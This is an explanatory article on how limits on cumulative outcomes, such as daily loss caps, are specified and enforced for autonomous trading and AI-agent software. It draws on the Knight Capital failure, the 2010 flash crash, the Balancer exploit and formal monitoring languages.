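# Limits on the Total Outcomes of Autonomous Software: How Cumulative Loss Caps Are Specified and Enforced

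## What is a limit on total outcomes, and how does it differ from correct code?

An aggregate outcome limit caps a quantity that software accumulates over many actions, such as the money a trading program loses in a day. It differs from a rule about individual actions because every action can follow its own rule while the total exceeds the limit. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives an example of this, which it calls a "cumulative sum violation". A company lets an AI program that buys office supplies spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. The program makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each purchase is under $100, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

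This can happen without an attack on the software. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital agent that brings forward several patients' discharges, each for a good reason, and so breaks a rule about observation time over the whole care pathway. It attributes this to guards that check each action separately and keep no history. Financial regulators drew the distinction earlier. The US market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". A separate clause requires them to reject orders whose price or size is erroneous, whether checked individually or over a short period.

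### The terms, on one trading program

Suppose a program buys and sells one company's shares on an exchange all day, and nobody approves the individual orders. A *trace* is the sequence of actions and events in one run of the program, such as the program sending an order, the exchange executing it, and the price moving. A limit on a total is a requirement on traces. As *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) points out, two refunds can each meet a $100 limit per refund but together exceed a $100 limit on the total, so a list of permitted single refunds cannot express the limit on the total.

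A *local check* tests one function, call or action with no record of the running total. A standard example in trading is the maximum order size, or "fat-finger" limit, which rejects any single order above a set quantity. It is the first control listed in *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from FIA, the futures industry's trade body.

A limit on a total has a *cap*, the number the total may not exceed, and a *window*, the period the total covers. The total either resets when the window ends or drops old entries as time passes. For the trading program, the cap might be $10,000 in losses and the window one trading day. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example of each kind of rule for money transfers. One policy compares the requested amount with a fixed number. The other adds the amount to what the team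 has spent in the past 24 hours and compares the sum with the team's budget. The second policy works only if the spending figure stays current while several agents act at once.

A *monitor* is a program that checks whether a trace meets a requirement. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) formally defines three possible verdicts: satisfied, violated, and not yet known. If the trading program is down $3,000 at noon, the verdict on its $10,000 cap is "not yet known", because afternoon trades could still push the loss past the cap. Once the loss passes $10,000, the verdict is "violated", and no later profit changes it (theorists call such a requirement a safety property). If the market closes without the loss ever passing $10,000, the verdict is "satisfied".

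A monitor of this type does not interfere with the program, a property that *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) includes in its account of verification monitors. A *gate* is a monitor that decides whether to allow each action before it takes effect. It applies a *hard limit*, which blocks the action. A *soft limit* only warns, or lets someone override it. The two can be used together. For example, FIA suggests rejecting orders that would breach a position limit and sending warnings as the position approaches that limit.

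A *circuit breaker* halts activity after a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Exchanges use the term for trading pauses after large price moves, but the same mechanism can halt a single program after large losses. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses the term for an unrelated technique for training language models. A *kill switch* stops a system immediately, without needing a threshold, and usually cancels its outstanding orders. FIA treats it as a last resort that a person triggers, using qualitative judgement, when other controls have failed.

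### What memory safety and function contracts guarantee

Memory safety concerns how a program uses the computer's memory. The US National Security Agency's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) describes the typical errors: a program reads or writes past the end of an array (a buffer overflow), or keeps using memory it has already released. Microsoft attributed 70 percent of its vulnerabilities from 2006 to 2018 to these errors.

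*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) makes the idea more exact by proving, for a small idealised language, that a piece of code can neither affect nor be affected by memory it cannot reach. So in the trading program, a bug in the code that draws price charts could not corrupt an order's quantity, provided the chart code has no reference to that quantity.

Memory safety is useful, but it has nothing to do with money. The compiler for the programming language Rust enforces memory safety in ordinary code, yet Rust's documentation still counts integer overflow and deleting the production database as "safe". Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* also lists incorrect results and non-termination. A memory-safe program can therefore do the wrong thing indefinitely.

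A function contract goes further and specifies what the code computes. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Amazon's verification tool for Rust, defines a contract as a precondition, which must hold when other code calls the function; a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns; and a write set, the memory the function may change. A proof of the contract covers every input that meets the precondition, whereas tests cover only a sample.

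The trading program's order function could have the precondition that the caller asks for between 1 and 100 shares at a price within 1 percent of the market price. Its postcondition could be that exactly one order has gone to the exchange, for the requested quantity at the requested price. Suppose engineers have proved that the function satisfies this contract.

### Half a million dollars with no contract broken

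Suppose the share trades at $50 all morning, so any price from $49.50 to $50.50 is valid. A fault in the strategy (the part of the program that decides what to trade) makes it repeatedly buy 100 shares at $50.50 and sell them at $49.50. Each purchase and each sale loses $50 relative to the market price. At five orders a second, the strategy calls the order function 10,000 times in about 33 minutes, and the firm loses $500,000. Every call meets the precondition and every order matches its request, so the loss is consistent with the proof.

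The maximum order size would not have helped, since no order is for more than 100 shares. A cap on the number of shares the program may hold would not have helped either, because the program never holds more than 100 at a time. That cap does limit a running total, but the total that needed a limit was the program's cumulative loss.

A stronger contract could have prevented the loss, but it would have had to include the running total, with a precondition that the day's loss so far, plus $50, stays within $10,000. Someone must then prove that the condition holds at every call, and the contract of every function that changes the total must specify the new total. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, show the same need to track a quantity across calls in C code. One function in their example counts the items in a list, and is safe only while the count fits in a machine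 integer. The first contract for the function that adds an item guaranteed only that some list would exist afterwards. Each function satisfied its contract, but nobody could verify a program that called them in sequence, because the contracts didn't track the list's length from one call to the next. The fix was a postcondition stating that the new list is the old one with the new item at its head.

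The length of a list depends only on code, but a trading loss also depends on market prices, which no software contract can constrain.

### Loss per step and number of steps

The arithmetic behind the example is short. Write ℓ₁ for the loss on the first step, ℓ₂ for the loss on the second, and so on. If no step loses more than w, the total after n steps satisfies

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ ≤ n·w.

The right-hand side limits the total only if n itself has a limit. Without one, a program that loses w at every step will exceed any cap C after more than C/w steps. If w is $50 and C is $10,000, the 201st trade at the maximum loss exceeds the cap. Lowering w only delays the breach. At $5 a trade, it takes 2,001 such trades, or about seven minutes at five trades a second.

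A limit on each trade can keep total losses within a $10,000 cap if each trade may lose at most half of what remains of the cap. The largest possible losses are then $5,000, $2,500, $1,250 and so on, which never add up to more than $10,000, however long the program runs. But this rule requires a record of earlier losses, so it is no longer a local check.

Sometimes the bound on n comes from the code itself. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which derives bounds on the resources programs use, analyzes a loop whose counter starts at an unknown value R and rises by 2 on each pass until it reaches 13 or more. The loop runs at most ⌈(13 − R)/2⌉ times, or not at all if R is 13 or more. Each pass executes four instructions, so the total is at most four times the maximum number of passes, plus one last test of the counter. If R is 1, the loop makes six passes and executes 24 instructions before the last test.

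Proving that a loop ends is weaker than proving that it ends soon. Delmas and colleagues verify a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. They prove that it terminates by showing that a 64-bit integer shrinks on every pass, which alone would allow about 18 quintillion passes. A separate fact about Euclid's algorithm lowers the limit to 93. The function is part of a rate limiter, which restricts how fast a system may act, and the limiter's own proof relies on a contract that guarantees only that the function's result is greater than zero. Verifying the function does not prove that the limiter keeps the rate down.

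The trading program's main loop has no fixed maximum like 13. It runs for as long as the market is open, and the number of orders depends on how often prices move, so someone has to impose n from outside. FIA describes a control that does this, the repeated automated execution limit, which disables a strategy after a set number of executions and re-entries to the market without human intervention. The strategy stays disabled until an authorised person re-enables it. With the limit set at 200 trades and w at $50, the faulty strategy would lose at most $10,000 per activation. If a supervisor re-enables it three times in a day, the day's loss can reach $40,000.

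### Before, during and after

Developers can limit a total by proving before the run that the program will stay within the limit, by refusing actions during the run that would exceed it, or by halting the program after the total crosses a threshold. These methods behave differently when applied to the trading program with its $10,000 daily cap.

Engineers can prove a loss cap before the market opens by writing the program so that it can send at most 200 orders a day and showing that no order can lose more than $50. The most it can lose in a day is then $10,000. The drawback is that the program must stop at 200 orders even on a day when every order made money.

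*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies this type of check to teams of AI agents before the first call to a language model. Each agent's own cost plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents must fit within its own budget. If this holds at every level, the whole team stays within the top-level budget, though the theorem also assumes that a tracker holds each agent to its budget during the run.

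During the run, a gate checks each order before the program sends it. It adds the order's worst-case loss of $50 to the day's loss so far and refuses the order if the sum exceeds $10,000. On the bad morning, it lets 200 orders through and blocks the next, but on a day when the program breaks even, it may let thousands through. The gate works only if its running total is accurate at the moment of every order and no order can lose more than $50.

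The last control is a circuit breaker, which in this example adds up the losses once a minute. At five orders a second, the faulty strategy makes 300 trades and loses $15,000 before the first count. The breaker then halts it with an *overshoot* of $5,000, the amount by which the final total exceeds the cap even though a control acted. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) raises this objection to the usual practice of killing a process once it exceeds a resource limit, because by then the program may have run up significant costs or done something irreversible. Still, the breaker reduces the morning's loss from $500,000 to $15,000, and it doesn't require a worst-case figure for each order.

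### Realised loss, unrealised loss and exposure

So far each loss has been final as soon as the program sold the shares. Usually the program holds shares for a while, so "the loss so far" can mean more than one thing. Suppose it buys 1,000 shares at $50, the price falls to $47, and it sells 400. It has a *realised loss* of $1,200 on the shares it sold, which is final. It also has an *unrealised loss* of $1,800 on the 600 it still holds, which will shrink if the price recovers and grow if it falls further. A cap that counts only realised losses would include only the $1,200, and the program could stay under it indefinitely by never selling shares that have fallen. FIA lists daily loss limits among the controls that brokers and trading firms may set, but doesn't define which losses count.

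*Exposure* is what the program could still lose on positions or commitments it has already taken on. The 600 shares are worth $28,200 at the current price, and the program would lose all of that if the company failed. Orders still waiting at the exchange add to exposure. If the program has an outstanding order to buy 500 more shares at $46, another $23,000 is at stake as soon as a seller accepts. FIA therefore advises firms to count such working orders when they test a new order against a position limit. If a program has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, its exposure has no upper bound, because the share price can rise without limit.

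Exposure can lead to very large losses. In 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital acquired several billion dollars of unwanted positions within 45 minutes and eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2013).

The n·w calculation also leaves out later losses on open positions. The $50 worst case measured how far a trade's price could differ from the market price at the moment of the trade, not how the shares' value might change afterward. A program that holds 600 shares and sends no further orders loses another $600 each time the price drops by a dollar, even though n stays the same. A gate that refuses every new order doesn't stop these losses, and if it also refuses sales, it makes matters worse because the program has to sell to exit the position.

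## How did acceptable individual steps add up to large losses?

Knight Capital lost real money in 2012 in the same way as the faulty strategy described above. Its software sent small orders tens of thousands of times a minute, and no control stopped it as the total grew. A futures sale in May 2010 and a theft from the Balancer exchange in November 2025 also consisted of steps that looked acceptable individually, but in those cases other kinds of totals grew too large.

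### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account of the Knight failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split a customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

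An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares already bought or sold for each parent order. When the count reached the size of the parent order, the router stopped sending child orders, so the customer's order size capped the total. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer had a working way to stop sending child orders.

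In July 2012 Knight installed new code to support a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders. The code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete.

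Only 212 parent orders directly triggered the fault, but they led to 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The average execution was about 100 shares, so a maximum order size would not have helped. Knight had a price check that kept an order's limit price within 9.5 percent of the best quoted price. But the check didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction, as the 212 were. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. The $460 million loss averaged about $115 per execution.

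Knight had already set a limit that these orders far exceeded, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Executions that its systems couldn't match to a parent order went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. A gross limit adds holdings and short sales together instead of offsetting them. Knight's gross position reached $6.65 billion, while the difference between the two sides was only about $350 million.

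Enforcement depended on people watching PMON, a tool that displayed positions after the trades were made. PMON didn't show the limits or send alerts, and in heavy trading its figures were late and inaccurate. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly identify the source because the account collected positions from several places.

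From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 automated e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which then began running Power Peg too.

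Knight's gross position grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, if the $2 million limit had blocked further orders, it would have started doing so within the first second. Knight eventually lost about 7 percent of its gross position, and the same percentage of $2 million is $140,000. A circuit breaker that reacted a minute late would have allowed about $150 million of positions and a loss of around $10 million. These figures assume steady growth, and the real pace probably varied. The account also held positions from other business, so strictly enforcing the $2 million limit might have blocked some legitimate orders.

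The limit that Power Peg once enforced would have been more precise. It kept a parent order from producing more shares than the customer asked for, which requires no dollar figure. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

Knight was also able to cap losses. According to a footnote in the SEC's order, it automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. On the router, though, a loss cap might have triggered later than a position cap. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. When a firm's own buying pushes the price up, the shares it has just bought can look profitable until it tries to sell them.

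Ordinary testing could have caught the fault, but more tests of the new code would not have, because the new code worked. According to the SEC, retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disabled count, and a second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. Each of these checks addresses one particular cause, while a firm-wide cap on positions doesn't depend on anyone predicting the cause. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk generated live quotes from data left over from a disaster recovery test. It fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

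### The futures sale of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale took 20 minutes. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, relays a *New York Times* report that the seller was Waddell & Reed and that a sale of this size would usually take five hours.

The speed came from the selling rule. The algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, published the findings of their joint investigation that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. According to their summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), share indices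 that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, as CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) reported.

A share-of-volume rule is weak because volume doesn't measure how much anyone wants to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. From 2:41 through 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent. Every resale counted as volume, and the algorithm sold faster as volume rose.

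A small model makes the feedback clearer. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute on their own account, and each contract the algorithm sells leads to k resales within the minute. The algorithm's sales then settle at

s = 0.09·B / (1 − 0.09·(1 + k)) contracts a minute.

With no resales, s is about a tenth of B, but with five resales per contract (k = 5) it is about a fifth, so the algorithm sells twice as fast even though no new buyers have arrived. If k is more than about 10, sales keep growing until the order is complete. The real market was more complicated, and k may have been well below 10.

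There is still disagreement about how much of the crash the sale caused. CME, which runs the market where the contracts traded, defended the sale as a legitimate hedge and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the orders were being executed. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" because traders had been nervous all day and buyers were already scarce. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) collects other explanations, including a build-up of orders from better-informed traders beforehand and a self-reinforcing loss of liquidity (the supply of willing buyers and sellers). *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that other trades triggered 95 percent of trading at the peak.

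CME's 1.3 percent is not very informative because it compares 20 minutes of selling with a whole day of trading. Even if the 95 percent estimate is right, a large sale could have set off the chain. Simulations also suggest that the sale mattered but wasn't enough alone. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) modelled a distressed seller and found that whether a crash happened depended critically on the seller's share of volume and the interval between its orders. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which either a smaller sell order or fewer high-frequency traders greatly reduced the fall.

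Limits at other firms made things worse. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* recounts regulators' findings that most participants automatically stopped trading when the sudden price change triggered their hard risk limits. Some high-frequency firms kept buying until they reached their limits on holdings or losses, then started selling. Each limit may have protected the firm that set it, but together they removed buyers from the market when buyers were most needed.

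The algorithm already had a limit of 75,000 contracts on its total sales. A cap on the fund's exposure wouldn't have stopped it either, because the sale was a hedge meant to reduce exposure. It had no limit on how many contracts it could sell within a short window. Over the usual five hours, the order would have averaged 250 contracts a minute instead of 3,750. At 250 a minute, the algorithm would have sold about 3,250 contracts by 2:45, roughly as many as the high-frequency traders held before they started selling.

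A price limit could also have worked. A rule that paused the sale after a 1 percent fall within five minutes would have triggered no later than 2:44. But other traders were also selling by then, and it's unclear whether the pause would have ended the fall.

The algorithm would probably have passed ordinary testing, because it did what its designers intended. A test on recorded market data wouldn't have revealed the feedback, since recorded volume doesn't rise in response to the orders under test. Finding it would have required a simulated market with traders who react to those orders, and the result would have depended on how well the simulation captured their behaviour under stress.

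### Balancer, 3 November 2025

Balancer is an exchange that runs as a set of programs on Ethereum and other blockchains. Some users deposit tokens in shared pools, and others swap one token for another at a price that a formula calculates from the pool's balances. Depositors receive pool tokens, which represent shares of the pool.

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in version 2 of Balancer's code. Balancer put the theft at $121.1 million in its post-mortem, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. In *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported a loss of $128.64 million in under 30 minutes.

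Balancer's programs store token amounts as whole numbers of a very small unit, which for many tokens is a billionth of a billionth of a token. Before pricing a swap, the pool multiplied the amount the user wanted by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. In an example from the attack given by Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the security firm OpenZeppelin, the attacker asked for 17 units at a rate of about 1.058. That makes 17.99, which the pool cut to 17, so it undercharged by about 5.5 percent. If the attacker had asked for 17 whole tokens, the dropped fraction would still have been less than one unit, and the percentage error would have been practically zero. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that the pool should have rounded this amount up, so that any error favoured the pool.

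Adding up these errors can't account for the loss. Even for a token worth $5,000, a trillion errors of one unit come to half a cent. The attackers had to make the error large relative to the pool, and they did this in stages:

1. Balancer lets a user chain many swaps together and settle only the net result at the end. The attacker used this to run up a debt in pool tokens, exchanging them for the pool's other tokens until the pool held only around 100,000 units or fewer of them.
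2. The attacker then repeated a set of three swaps. One left the pool with 18 units of a token, the next took 17 of them and triggered the rounding error, and the last moved tokens back so that the cycle could start again. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) traced an attack with 25 such rounds.
3. Each round lowered the figure that the formula used as the pool's total value, and with it the price of a pool token. The attacker bought back pool tokens at the depressed price, cleared the debt, and kept the difference.

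The errors in the middle stage compounded. If each round took 5 percent off the pool's calculated value, 25 rounds would leave 28 percent of it. The final stage then applied the false price to pool tokens that represented the pool's real deposits. A one-unit bound on each rounding error could not serve as w in the n·w calculation, because one unit could be a negligible or a large share of what the pool held.

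### What Balancer's auditors had checked

Balancer's developers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In an earlier version of the comment, they also wrote that there was no error unless someone overrode the scaling factor, the number by which the pool multiplies amounts. In September 2021, the developers added the type of pool that attackers later exploited, and it overrode the scaling factor to include exchange rates.

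Four firms reviewed parts of version 2, but none identified the whole fault. Brener and colleagues point out that OpenZeppelin's two audits in 2021 covered pools without the exchange-rate change. OpenZeppelin's *Balancer Contracts Audit*, which reviewed Balancer's original contracts, had found that rounding didn't always favour the pool. It rated the problem as low severity but warned that exploiting it might be profitable "under extreme conditions".

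According to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the firm reported the same vulnerability in another type of pool in October 2021, but marked it "undetermined severity" because it couldn't establish whether anyone could exploit it there. The mathematical library was outside the scope of the firm's September 2022 review of the pools that attackers later drained.

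In 2022 Certora went further than a manual review and proved that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the recorded supply, and that the pool can't create new pool tokens without an increase in its assets. Both properties concern totals, but the attack didn't need to violate either, because it reduced the value of each pool token, which neither property covers. Certora notes that its proofs used simplified versions of the pool's mathematical functions, which can hide small rounding errors that compound.

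All these firms were explaining their own work after an expensive failure, so their accounts of what was out of scope are partly a defence of that work. They agree on the technical cause, and BlockSec's separate analysis matches theirs.

### Which limit would have stopped the Balancer theft?

Certora identifies two properties that would have exposed the fault. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a user with more than they started with, and no operation should lower the value of a pool token. The second property is a limit on total loss, set at zero. A gate could compare a pool token's value before and after each chain of swaps and cancel the whole chain if the value dropped.

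The gate would need some tolerance for harmless rounding. A tolerance of 0.01 percent per chain would still have blocked an attack that took most of a pool's funds. But this tolerance again limits only single steps, and about 7,000 chains that each used all of it would halve the pool token's value. The gate would therefore also need to keep a running total of the falls in value it permits.

A cap on withdrawals could have limited the loss even with the pricing fault in place. BlockSec found that the attacker carried out the swaps in one transaction and withdrew the proceeds in another, so the cap would have taken effect after the swaps, at the withdrawal. If it had allowed 5 percent of a pool's deposits to leave per hour, a half-hour attack could have removed only about 5 percent of that pool. The cap would also have delayed honest depositors trying to withdraw.

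A pause was the control that did work on the day. ForkLog reports that an automatic monitoring system suspended the newer version 6 of the affected pools, which according to AMBCrypto protected $19.3 million. The older version 5 pools suffered most of the damage because the period in which Balancer could pause them had expired. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) reports that Balancer's chief executive proposed winding the exchange down in September 2026, after efforts to rebuild its revenue had failed.

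Testing could have found the rounding error. During its first audit in April 2021, Trail of Bits found similar errors with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. That October it recommended fuzzing the rounding direction of every calculation. But the results were hard to judge, because an error of one unit in one swap looks harmless. A useful test had to run long sequences of swaps on a nearly empty pool and then check the value of a pool token.

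Automated tools may now be better at finding such sequences. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes an AI auditing tool, Heimdallr, that detected the Balancer fault and 16 of 19 other recent major exploits. But the test used code that attackers had already broken, and finding faults there is easier than deciding in advance which of many small rounding errors deserves attention.

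## How is a limit on a total written down precisely?

Knight's unenforced $2 million limit at least defined the total as holdings plus short sales in one account. An instruction such as "never lose more than $10,000" is less precise. Two engineers could follow it faithfully and build monitors that give different results for the same trading day. Someone has to decide what counts as a loss, whether gains offset losses, how to value shares the program still holds, and whose trades to add together. The instruction also has to state what period the limit covers and whether it applies at every moment or only at the close.

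### Three totals from one trading day

Let P(t) be the program's profit so far at time t: its cash plus the value of its shares at the current market price, minus what it had at the start of the day. Traders call this use of current prices marking to market. Three totals that a cap might apply to are:

- Gross spending: G(t) = the sum of quantity × price over all purchases up to time t
- Net loss: N(t) = −P(t) if P(t) is negative, and 0 otherwise
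- Drawdown, the fall from the highest point so far: D(t) = (the largest P(s) for any s up to t) − P(t)

Here is a short log, in which prices move steadily between entries.

| Time | Event | Gross spending | Profit | Net loss | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Buys 1,000 shares at $50 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 11:00 | Sells 1,000 at $58 | $50,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 12:00 | Buys 1,000 at $56 | $106,000 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
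| 14:00 | Price reaches $43 | $106,000 | −$5,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 |
| 15:55 | Sells 1,000 at $47 | $106,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |

Gross spending exceeds a $10,000 cap with the first purchase, drawdown exceeds it shortly before 14:00, and net loss never exceeds it.

A cap on gross spending suits a program that buys things it can't resell, like the office-supplies agent in the first section. For a trading program, gross spending mostly measures how much it trades. The program would exceed even a $100,000 spending cap at noon, although it never has more than $56,000 invested. A net loss cap lets the program lose everything it has earned and then another $10,000. A drawdown cap reacts sooner when a strategy stops working after a good morning, but it can also stop a program that is still well ahead on the day. Whoever sets a drawdown cap must also decide whether the highest point carries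 over from previous days.

The other choices can change whether the program complies with the drawdown cap, even when the log is the same. If only realised profits count, the total stays at $8,000 until the last sale, and the drawdown never exceeds $9,000. If the cap applies only at the close, the drawdown is again $9,000. The program complies in both cases, even though at 14:00 it was $13,000 below its peak and nobody knew where the price would stop.

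The limit must also specify whose trades to add together. Ten programs with a net loss cap of $10,000 each can lose $100,000 in total. A single cap on the firm's net loss avoids this, but it allows one program's gains to mask another's losses. If one program is up $30,000 and another is down $35,000, the firm's net loss is only $5,000. A firm that wants to limit both its total loss and the loss from any one program needs both kinds of cap.

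### The midnight problem

Suppose a firm caps losses at $100,000 per calendar day. A program loses $95,000 at 23:58 and another $95,000 at 00:02. It has lost $190,000 in four minutes without exceeding the cap on either day. Any cap that resets has this weakness, because a program can lose the full amount just before the reset and again just after. Resetting while the market is closed helps if the program trades on one exchange, but not if it runs around the clock.

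A sliding window always counts the losses from the past 24 hours. After the first loss, the program would have only $5,000 left until 23:58 the next evening. A sliding total takes more memory than one that resets, which is a single number, because the monitor must record when each loss happened so that it can drop it later. Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring*, point out that the number of entries in a window can grow without limit, so they divide the window into intervals and store one summary for each. A monitor with hourly summaries would need 25 to always cover 24 hours, since the current hour is incomplete.

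A net loss measured over a sliding window can also grow when the program does nothing. Say a program with a 24-hour window gains $8,000 at 11:00 on Monday and loses $15,000 that afternoon, for a net loss of $7,000. At 11:00 on Tuesday the gain drops out of the window, and the net loss jumps to $15,000. This can't happen with a sliding sum of losses alone, because removing a loss from the window lowers the total.

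Neither type of window limits losses in the long run. Under a cap of $100,000 a day, a program can lose $3 million in 30 days without breaking the rule, so a firm may want a monthly cap as well.

### A daily cap in temporal logic

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "at some time in the past". Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2015), in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations*, took a version that can already refer to data and to time limits, and added sums, counts and averages. Their opening example limits each user's credit card withdrawals to $10,000 in 31 days. The same pattern gives a daily loss cap for trading programs:

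□ ∀p. ∀s. [SUMₐ a, i. ◆[0, 86400) loss(p, i, a)](s; p) → s ≤ 10000

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- loss(p, i, a) is an entry in the log: trade number i by program p lost a dollars.
- ◆ means "at some time in the past, or now", and [0, 86400) restricts this to less than 86,400 seconds ago, which is 24 hours.
- SUMₐ adds up the amounts a, and "a, i" lists the variables that differ from one entry in the sum to the next.
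- (s; p) names the result s and produces a separate result for each program p.
- → s ≤ 10000 means that this result must be at most 10,000.
- ∀p. ∀s. applies the rule to every program and its total.
- □ means "always", so the rule must hold at every point in the trace.

Most of the earlier choices now correspond to a symbol. Moving p from the result to the list of summed variables would give one total for the whole firm. Adding a condition after □ that the market is closing would make the limit apply only at the close. If the log also records gains as negative losses, the sum becomes a net loss.

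The kind of window the formula describes depends on the unit of time. Times in this logic are whole numbers, and if they count seconds, the formula describes a sliding window. If the log recorded only dates, the matching interval would be [0, 1), which covers only entries with today's date. The total would then reset at midnight, and the two losses of $95,000 would again comply with a $100,000 cap.

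Without the trade number i, the formula can greatly understate the total loss, because the logic works with sets of facts and a set contains identical facts only once. Basin and colleagues give the example of Bob, who withdraws 9 and 3 and then, three days later, another 3. The sum comes out as 12 instead of 15 unless each withdrawal carries something that makes it unique, such as a timestamp. The faulty strategy from the first section lost $50 on each of 10,000 trades, or $500,000 in total. Without i, the formula would put that loss at $50. Adding timestamps in whole seconds would raise the figure to only $100,000, because five trades shared each second.

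The logic can also express caps that change, such as whichever limit a user set most recently. An ordinary database query can compute the same sums, but whoever writes the query has to spell out all the reasoning about time. On a synthetic log of 500 users over 2,000 days, Basin and colleagues' monitor, an extension of a tool called MonPoly, checked the withdrawal cap in 48 seconds, while the database PostgreSQL took 1,650 seconds. A specialised stream-processing tool took 14 seconds, but its query language had limited support for reasoning about time. Hublet, Lima and colleagues later built a tool, described in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, that can enforce policies with sums as well as monitor them, at rates of up to 1,000 to 10,000 events a second.

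A rule can be checked only against a log that records the facts it depends on. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran MonPoly on recorded runs from three collections used to test the safety of AI agents. None of the three recorded real timestamps, so they can't be used to check a limit over a time window. The researchers had to write their own logs to test a rule against operating a device three times within six hours. Some rule languages also lack built-in support for time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents one such language for AI agents and notes, in discussing future extensions, that rate limits therefore need manual bookkeeping with timestamps.

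### Stream languages and counters

Stream languages take an approach closer to a spreadsheet. The input is a column of values that grows as the program runs, and equations define further columns. In Lola, which D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in *LOLA*, designed for monitoring circuits and embedded systems, a drawdown cap takes three lines:

```
peak     = max(peak[-1, 0], profit)
drawdown = peak - profit
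trigger (drawdown > 10000)
```

The expression peak[-1, 0] means the previous value of peak, or 0 if there isn't one yet. Each new profit figure either sets a new peak or leaves the old one in place, and the trigger reports a violation when the drawdown passes $10,000. The monitor needs to store only one earlier value, however long the program runs.

A calendar-day cap needs a running sum that returns to zero:

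```
total = loss + ite(newday, 0, total[-1, 0])
trigger (total > 10000)
```

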